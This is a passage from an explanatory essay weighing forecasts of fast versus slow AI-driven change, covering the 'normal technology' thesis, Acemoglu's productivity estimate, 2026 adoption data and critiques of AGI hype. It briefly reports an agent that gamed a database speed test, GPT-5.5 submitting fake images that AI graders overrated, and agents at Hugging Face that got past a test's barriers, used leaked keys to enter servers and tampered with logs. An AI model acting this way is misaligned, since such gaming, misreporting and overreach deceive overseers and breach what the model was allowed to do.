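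Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they tested may not be essential to faster progress. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid gains on narrow, measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubts that they will lead to AI that improves itself across the board. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about work that has a fast part and a slow part. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

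overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The sceptics' conclusion that AI would speed up research only a little overall depends on what fraction of the work it speeds up, which nobody has measured. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% about fifty times. *AI 2027*'s latest update relies on an estimate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7, which would require AI to be speeding up at least 41% of the work.

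The law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A laboratory with cheap agents that run around the clock could shift its effort towards problems they can solve, or have them try a thousand weak ideas instead of the three that a person with good judgement would try. The sceptics reply that other limits would then start to matter, such as the supply of chips and the time needed to collect data from real-world experiments.

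An agent that is trying to improve a measure can score well without doing the intended task. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which an agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test. The test values followed a pattern, so the agent had stopped storing the data and calculated each answer on request. People spotted this trick, but a company that relies on thousands of automatic improvements has to catch all the subtler ones too.

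Some open-ended work could become verifiable if AI learned to judge research reliably. Developers could then train models on research much as they now train them on mathematics. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' own reviewer rejected the bad papers every time, but it was given no good papers and might have rejected those too. On the Remote Labor Index, AI graders overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model itself. An inexpensive next step would be to mix strong human papers with the agents' papers, hide who wrote them, and test whether AI reviewers can tell the good from the bad.

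## Would highly capable AI change the economy quickly?

An agent that could do good research and finish every freelance project would still change little until people bought it, trusted it and rearranged their work around it. Because of this delay, Kapoor and Narayanan predict in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects will take decades even if models keep improving quickly.

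### The normal-technology thesis

The essay separates several processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces a method, such as the LLM. Innovation turns the method into a product. Diffusion starts when people and firms adopt the product, and continues while organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Slides on Kapoor and Narayanan's framework give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and reasons it takes time.

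| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

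A benchmark record belongs to the top row, so on its own it is poor evidence about the bottom one.

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need experience from real use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but critical guide to the essay, contrasts this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years because developers had to test each version on real roads. Kapoor and Narayanan think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. Much of the knowledge it requires is either a trade secret or never written down.

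Kapoor and Narayanan's model case is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which barely raised productivity. The gains came when each machine got its own small motor, according to a summary of David's work in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Without heavy shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order the materials passed through. Kapoor and Narayanan put the delay at 40 years. Similarly, an office today might use a chatbot to fill in its old forms faster when it would gain more by abolishing them.

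Steam power was slow to change the economy. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that its benefits came only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were a small part of the economy. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy becomes 10% more productive, the whole economy gains only 0.2%.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect safety failures, and the regulation they provoke, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, did well in internal tests but in practice missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

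*AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and its effects were immediate, but the paper argues that neither will be true of AGI. It also distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A model might know enough to be a medical researcher, but it can't do the job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so whether a system qualifies depends as much on the world as on the system, and nobody can test it in a laboratory.

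They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should have no consequences for businesses or governments. When two prominent executives announced AGI in September 2026, interest rates barely moved. This was only a partial test of the conclusion, because investors may not have believed the executives.

Radiology is a better example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show a projection that the profession will grow for decades, and he doesn't attribute this to any skill at which radiologists still beat AI. This suggests that a job can survive even after people lose the advantage over AI that seemed to justify it.

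### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, put a number on slow change in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation uses a standard result in economics. For small changes,

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and tasks count in proportion to their economic value. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years:

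0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6% of all tasks

For the saving, he averaged two experiments, on writing and customer service, which suggested that AI cuts labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of such tasks, so

0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144, or 14.4% of total cost

Multiplying the two results gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and check. Both estimates amount to less than 0.1% a year, which would be too small to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

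Changing his inputs shows which of them matters most.

| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| AI does the affected tasks with no human labour | 2.5% |
| Firms use AI for every task it could help with | 2.9% |
| Both of these | 10.6% |
| Both, and AI could help with half of all tasks | 27% |

The cost saving can't rise to more than 3.7 times his figure unless AI also saves capital, because at that point the tasks need no labour. The share of tasks AI takes on could rise more than twentyfold. So the result depends mainly on that share, which is also the input with the weakest evidence. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one job. An agent that can use the firm's existing software needs much less custom work. The 19.9% comes from ratings made in 2023, before agents could work through long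 tasks.

Acemoglu's critics mostly accept his formula but change the inputs. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied it with a different reading of the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, slightly more than Acemoglu expects in a decade. In the Goldman Sachs report *Gen AI* (June 2024), the bank's Joseph Briggs forecast a 9% gain over ten years, assuming that AI would automate 25% of work tasks. Acemoglu, interviewed in the same report, stood by his view that few if any transformative changes would come within a decade.

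AI use may already have raised productivity by more than Acemoglu's estimate for ten years, or by far less. An August 2024 survey that Kapoor and Narayanan cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This implied a rise in output per hour of between 0.125% and 0.875%. Multiplying by labour's share of costs, as Acemoglu does, gives a gain of 0.07% to 0.47%. That is between about a tenth of his ten-year total and most of it, less than two years after ChatGPT came out.

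The estimate is useful against claims that chatbots will quickly make everyone rich by speeding up existing office work, but much less so against predictions that AI will make scientific discoveries or create new industries, because Acemoglu left both out of the calculation. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the bottom rows of the table are rough.

### Would AGI do away with bureaucracy?

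The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi disagree with enthusiasts who think AGI would remove the slow institutions that all these delays depend on. In the subtitle of their May 2026 essay, *AI as Social Technology*, they write that AGI "does not hold out the promise of truly post-human bureaucracy."

They define a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. They argue that an LLM is another because it connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text, though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. On this view, a government department that installs an LLM adds one social technology to another. In an office that decides disability claims, for example, a model might read every claim in seconds, but people would still have to settle what counts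 as a disability, who can appeal and who is responsible for mistakes. The model would also bring in the assumptions of thousands of writers from outside the office.

Farrell and Shalizi draw heavily on Herbert Simon, an organisation theorist and AI pioneer. Simon explained bureaucracy partly by the limits of the human mind. Nobody can attend to everything, so an organisation divides decisions among many people. This is a problem for their argument, because a machine with far wider attention might need far less bureaucracy. Their argument is stronger for bureaucracy's other purpose, settling matters between people who want different things. A very capable AI could make an enormous economic change by replacing nine tenths of the staff in a disability office, and still leave the rules, the appeals and the minister in place.

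Farrell and Shalizi regard AI as a further stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago, and think it is impossible to predict the consequences. Their essay is a good reason to distrust scenarios in which institutions simply disappear, but it doesn't predict whether change will be fast or slow.

### What the 2026 data show

The two views of diffusion imply different results for firms and workers.

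| Measure | If diffusion is slow | If diffusion is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Business adoption | Many people try AI, but few depend on it | Most firms soon use it every day |
| Profits | Little effect for years while firms reorganise | Early adopters' gains spread quickly |
| Young workers' jobs | Small, patchy effects | Large falls in hiring wherever AI can do the work |

Adoption so far looks closer to what we would expect if AI changed the economy slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Most businesses are small, so the share of workers with access to AI is probably higher than the share of businesses using it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use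 AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

AI has also been slow to affect profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before. This is weaker evidence of slow change than it seems, because firms often spend money on training and reorganisation before they see any return. Productivity then dips before it climbs, a pattern economists call a J-curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that today's figures fit both slow integration and the early part of such a curve. Competition can also hide gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer arguments, neither firm necessarily earns more, and the client is no better off.

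The evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

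The 19% gap fits a slow transformation of the economy in which one group feels the effects early, though it is large for a technology that is supposed to spread over decades. Hiring is one of the first things that can change, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without reorganising anything. Firms may also be cutting back because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not it can do it now.

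Differences between earlier studies also help to explain why people disagree so much. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of studies up to that year, found large effects in experiments and on freelance websites, but only modest ones in labour-force surveys and official records. Experiments measure what happens when someone uses AI on a suitable task, while official records also include people who didn't use it and tasks it didn't suit.

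Observers mostly report that AI has changed daily life little. After a few weeks away from work, Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, though he expects a revolution that could last a century. In November, the newsletter *How to Think About Technology* published a talk to historians that described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal it was boring.

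### The case for speed

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, is the fullest reply to Kapoor and Narayanan. It argues that they focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. The sepsis tool had to go through a hospital's meetings, budget and training sessions, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper says that because ChatGPT can follow ordinary requests, using it is more like consulting a junior colleague than installing a machine. The two teams have since published a joint essay on what they agree about.

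The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are so far apart that each side can easily find a survey that supports its view. Both sides would have better evidence if they measured how often doctors use AI and what they do with its answers.

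**AI may automate its own adoption.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. An AI agent might be able to redesign the office that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. If he is right, electrification is a poor guide to how quickly organisations would adopt AI, which is where Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the comparison most.

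In the CRUX project's iPhone test, an agent ten times as fast would have saved about 40 minutes, but Apple's approval would still have taken ten days. Apple could also use AI to speed up its reviews, but only if it chose to trust the AI's judgement. This suggests that self-adopting AI would greatly shorten the technical part of the delay, but would shorten the rest only as quickly as people gave up their right to check.

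**Software spreads faster than machinery.** People can use an AI model on computers they already own, without building a new factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says the right comparison is with smartphones, search and social media, which spread over years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that fast deployment does not mean fast diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after it gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

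Those figures are from 2025 or earlier, and programming has moved much faster since. According to the same critique, Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 90% of its own code. Kapoor and Narayanan can explain this, because programmers like new tools and can easily test the results. But "decades" already looks wrong for software, and it may also prove wrong for other fields where a computer can check the work.

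**A few users may matter more than average adoption.** The *AI 2027* group focuses mostly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own model for research, and its staff are among the world's most skilled users. If AI greatly speeds up research there, it hardly matters at first that only a quarter of businesses use it. The group also expects the resulting superintelligence to help overcome the bureaucracy that slows everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Surveys of ordinary firms can't settle this disagreement.

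**Highly capable AI could be dangerous before it is widely adopted.** Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, but they argue that society has coped with superhuman attack tools before. Programs that search for security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

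Slow adoption could also create a security risk, which counts against this part of the thesis. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to adopt AI defences, while criminals can use a new model the day it comes out. A hospital that delays might keep its clerks employed for longer but leave its computers open to attack.

### What could prove the thesis wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, because its core claim is that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. No model release could refute that claim. They decline the *AI 2027* group's requests to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview.

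Whether AI is "normal" is also hard to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI, and that a slow transformation could still be unlike any before it. This is fair, but it concerns what to call the change rather than how fast it will happen. The paper's author thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

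The prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy can be tested. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, so several years of 10% growth in a large, rich country would refute it, but by then the change would already be obvious. New firms would give an earlier sign. Reorganisation takes decades mainly because existing organisations have buildings, contracts and habits to replace. If companies built around AI agents took over much of accounting or insurance within three or four years, the slowness of existing firms would no longer delay change. If such companies keep failing for the same reasons as existing firms, such as customers' distrust or delays in regulatory approval, the prediction will look much stronger.

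Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because the events are too random. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (Hindustan Times, September 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots, on questions that were not all about geopolitics. If people are already near the limit, the prediction implies a tie. The bots had trailed by 20 points a year earlier, so the next few rounds should show whether they stop at the human level or pass it.

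Recursive self-improvement is the largest exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. In 2025 they wrote that the framework would hold even if AI improved itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a break with past patterns. If this exception covers every case in which AI changes the economy quickly, the framework predicts very little.

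Kapoor and Narayanan could close the gap by committing to the stronger 2025 version of their claim. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests a test. If that acceleration continues for several years while growth, profits and employment elsewhere still change slowly, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right about the hardest case. If growth, profits and employment elsewhere start changing faster too, the bottlenecks were weaker than they thought.

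## Whose interests do claims of imminent AGI serve?

Governments plan budgets and laws years ahead, so a forecast of AGI can affect public spending long before anyone knows whether it was right. Some critics therefore study the forecasts instead of the AI systems, tracing who made a claim, who heard it, and what funding or policy followed.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with Masayoshi Son, who told a press conference with Donald Trump and Sam Altman on 21 January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They were launching Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. Son's company, SoftBank, was a main investor, so he needed lenders and officials to believe that so much computing would be useful. A researcher can establish all this from public records, without access to any model. The records don't show whether Son was right, or whether the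 talk of AGI made a difference, since the partners had presumably settled the plan before he spoke.

### The argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute made the broadest version of this critique in 2025, when it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued that AGI is so vague and supposedly so powerful that invoking it overrides any ordinary objection. If residents oppose a data centre because of its emissions, the developer would normally have to show that the benefits justify them. But if the data centre might help to build a machine that solves climate change, no present harm seems large enough to justify stopping it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similar argument when he dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve the problem anyway.

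AI Now thinks claims of imminent AGI mainly help a few large companies. These companies already control the data and computing that bigger models need, and investors will keep paying for more as long as AGI seems close. Governments get an excuse to neglect the effects of existing AI. The losers include people who know a particular field, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, because talk of AGI leads people to treat AI specialists as experts on everything. AI Now gives the example of a paper in *Nature* which reported that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors.

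Schmidt's remark and the chemists' criticism are on record, but the wider effects are an inference. AI Now didn't estimate how much investors would have spent without the talk of AGI, and ChatGPT's popularity gave them another reason to spend. AI Now also drew a parallel with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar American programme of the 1980s that fell short of its goals. The parallel is a fair warning that governments can overpay for promises about AI, but it is weak evidence of what today's very different methods can do. AI Now's evidence on that question was a survey from early 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

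Hanna and Bender make a stronger accusation, that claims of AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who has said AI will "crash wages" while making goods almost free. They also cite Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a small share of access to AGI. These statements show that some very rich people imagine a future with much less paid work. But those people may sincerely expect AGI, so the statements don't establish that they are using it as a cover.

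Some of the evidence isn't about AGI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, suggested that AI could help with traffic and homelessness, a claim that doesn't depend on believing in AGI. Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters of the ban also had a simpler reason, which was that companies dislike following 50 sets of rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 about a month after the essay came out.

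### Where the idea came from

At the end of their essay, Hanna and Bender recommend *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who wanted to explain why so many people treat AGI as an obvious goal. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four movements hope that technology will transform human beings or replace them with something better. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

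Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, which aimed to improve the human race through selective breeding. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. They also trace people and money from the movements into AI. Ben Goertzel, who helped make "AGI" a common term, also wrote a cosmist manifesto, and donors close to these movements gave early support to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

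These connections are well documented. Gebru and Torres's inference from them, that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the effort to build AGI, is much harder to establish. Ideas change as they pass from one group to another, and an engineer may join OpenAI for the salary without having heard of cosmism. The movements also disagree about what to do. Some effective altruists helped to fund AI laboratories, and others campaign to slow them down. The paper's other main argument, that nobody can properly test the safety of a machine with no defined purpose, does not depend on this history.

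### The letter to the European Commission

This kind of criticism had its fullest test in Brussels. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On 20 May, at a conference on the EU's budget, she presented that expectation as the Commission's own. She said officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

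The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed an access-to-documents request to find out what evidence she had. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited professional knowledge within its departments, the scientific literature and four people: Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and Turing Award winner.

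On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter from scientists, 73 of them according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They came from computer science, psychology, sociology and other fields, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. In the letter's opening, quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the signatories told von der Leyen that she had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they asked her to withdraw her statement about AI, check companies' marketing carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. Within a week more than 200 people had signed.

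The opening names Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources but leaves out Bengio, who doesn't run an AI company and has spent years warning about the technology. His inclusion in the Commission's list means that "marketing" only partly described where the forecast came from. The list was still poor support for a date, because it named four prominent people who take rapid progress seriously and nobody known for doubting it.

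A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's "we expect", though slightly less so because she had said AI would "approach" human reasoning rather than reach it. Some reports of the letter dropped that distinction. In a LessWrong forum discussion headed *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, one reader took her remark as reflecting a general shift towards shorter timelines rather than trying to make a prediction.

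According to RTÉ, the ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the Commission's answer. This was embarrassing because the answer was about the quality of the Commission's sources. But the link suggests only that someone used a chatbot while preparing the answer, not that a chatbot supplied the forecast.

### What followed from the forecast?

Von der Leyen mentioned AI to argue for a more flexible budget. Officials had allocated 90% of the current one in advance, and she argued that nobody could foresee new technologies, floods or heatwaves so far ahead. The Commission would benefit most directly from her argument, because it would gain more freedom over its spending. She could have made the same case by citing uncertainty about AI, without giving a date for human-level reasoning. AI companies could benefit too, because she also proposed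 a fund for strategic industries, including AI.

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) gives better evidence that AGI forecasts had entered policy. Kris Shrishak is a senior fellow at the ICCL and signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and cite the EU's aim to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

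Their other costs have less to do with AGI. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT. Its own chatbot project will cost about €7 million over three years, but a chatbot can be useful to officials even if AGI never arrives.

Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan link the forecast to deregulation in Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026). Nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed to narrow the legal definition of personal data, let developers train AI on some sensitive data, and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. Bieker and Nolan blame a fear of missing out on AI. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they also describe two influential reports on Europe's weak competitiveness as a cause. Mario Draghi, who wrote one of them, demanded a "radical simplification" of data-protection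 law to help European companies catch up. The Commission had also announced in February, three months before the budget speech, that it would drop a proposed AI liability law.

People also lobby for AI money without promising AGI. In October 2026, a group of 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and others wrote to EU leaders about the 2028–2034 budget that von der Leyen had been discussing. Their letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), warns mainly that Europe is falling behind its rivals. That fear could justify much of the same spending even if everyone agreed that AGI was decades away.

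### Does a motive make a claim false?

Amodei, Huang and Altman had an obvious reason to exaggerate, so von der Leyen should have looked for evidence that didn't depend on their word. But their motive doesn't mean the forecast was wrong. She expected AI to "approach human reasoning" the following year, 2026, when it solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Her forecast was, if anything, too modest for mathematics, though it was much less accurate for open-ended research.

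Many people who take AGI seriously don't sell it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton head the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, ahead of Altman and Amodei. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that Hinton also signed an October 2025 petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, alongside Prince Harry and the conservative activist Steve Bannon. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development, which would be an odd way to promote their own products. Euronews covered the letter in *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026).

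AI Now replies that warnings also work as advertising, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage governments to back American companies in a race with China. This may well be true of some warnings. But if critics count both boasts and warnings as marketing, nothing a company says about AGI could count against their theory. It would be fairer to ask what people risk by making a statement. An employee who asks for a slowdown risks something, whereas an executive who announces AGI at a product launch usually doesn't. Someone who takes a risk to give a warning can still be mistaken.

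A politician can also take the forecasts seriously without doing what the industry wants. Von der Leyen herself called for a slower pace in September 2026, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

The same scrutiny of interests applies to sceptics. Hanna and Bender end their essay by recommending their own book and the paper by Gebru, who founded DAIR, the institute where Hanna works. DAIR depends on funding from foundations concerned with inequality, and Yann LeCun's investors will profit if language models disappoint. A successful book earns almost nothing compared with Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, but a critic who wants readers to judge *The AI Con* on its evidence has to judge Altman's claims the same way.

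### Disputes among the critics

Some critics think the Princeton group has conceded too much. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about technology in education, asked what had changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* and their description of AI as "normal technology". She doesn't believe AI has started to work as advertised, and suspects people have simply got used to the false claims.

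Watters mainly objects to the idea of progress behind the word "normal". Comparing AI with electricity suggests that it will eventually spread everywhere and that people can influence only how it spreads. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America and argued that engineers presented their work as neutral progress while serving the companies and military agencies that paid for it. On this view, a school should be able to refuse AI altogether, rather than just get time to adapt.

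Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous and that she hasn't kept up with Narayanan and Kapoor's later work. Their argument does leave room for choice, since it depends on institutions being able to slow a technology down. But STABL, which they helped found, treats resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as obstacles, so Watters has identified a real disagreement. She also rejects predictions that AI will destroy humanity, because they give technology all the power to act.

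Other writers accuse critics of not taking AI seriously enough. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has mocked and ignored AI instead of studying it, though it makes an exception for Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned about AI's dangers. Kagan-Kans quotes four left-leaning magazines that describe language models as little more than machines for predicting or rearranging words. He traces this view largely to Bender and the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper she wrote with Gebru and others, and thinks the view was perhaps defensible in 2023. He opens with a similar complaint from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, a company with its own interest in how the left talks about AI.

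The charge is fair against the magazines, whose descriptions can't explain the new mathematics. It is less fair against AI Now and DAIR, which have studied AI in workplaces and public services for years. But they have done little to test what the newest models can do, which limits how useful their advice can be. A nurses' union negotiating over AI needs to know both who profits from it and whether next year's model could do half the paperwork on a ward.

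A recent dispute about language shows the same weakness. After Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that such terms misdirect public concern and distort the law. Sinha also objected to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports of an incident at Hugging Face, in which AI agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked passwords or keys to enter the company's servers, and tampered with the logs. Sinha may be right that the phrase wrongly suggests a mind with its own intentions, but the company's security staff would still have had to remove the agents.

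## How do sceptical institutes differ from existential-risk institutes?

Critics of talk about superintelligence often have in mind a particular set of institutes that study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Three of these institutes are older than Data & Society.

- *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).* Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found it in 2000, hoping to build superintelligence, but soon decided that this would be disastrous without a way to control it. After two decades of mostly technical research, MIRI now campaigns for an international halt.
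- *Future of Humanity Institute.* The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005. The philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.
- *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.* The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, started this Cambridge centre in 2012. It also studies pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.
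- *Future of Life Institute.* Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded it in 2014. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Gary Marcus signed.
- *Center for AI Safety.* Dan Hendrycks co-founded it in 2022. Besides publishing the one-sentence statement on extinction, it builds benchmarks.
- *AI Futures Project.* Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, directs this Californian group, which wrote *AI 2027*. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compares the scenario to a "choose your own adventure" story.

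Most of the money in this field comes from people who got rich in technology. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder, and mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or make grants, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The listed funders' figures total roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because the compiler guessed many of the amounts and some money appears twice. Much of the money also goes to technical research and training rather than to the six institutes above.

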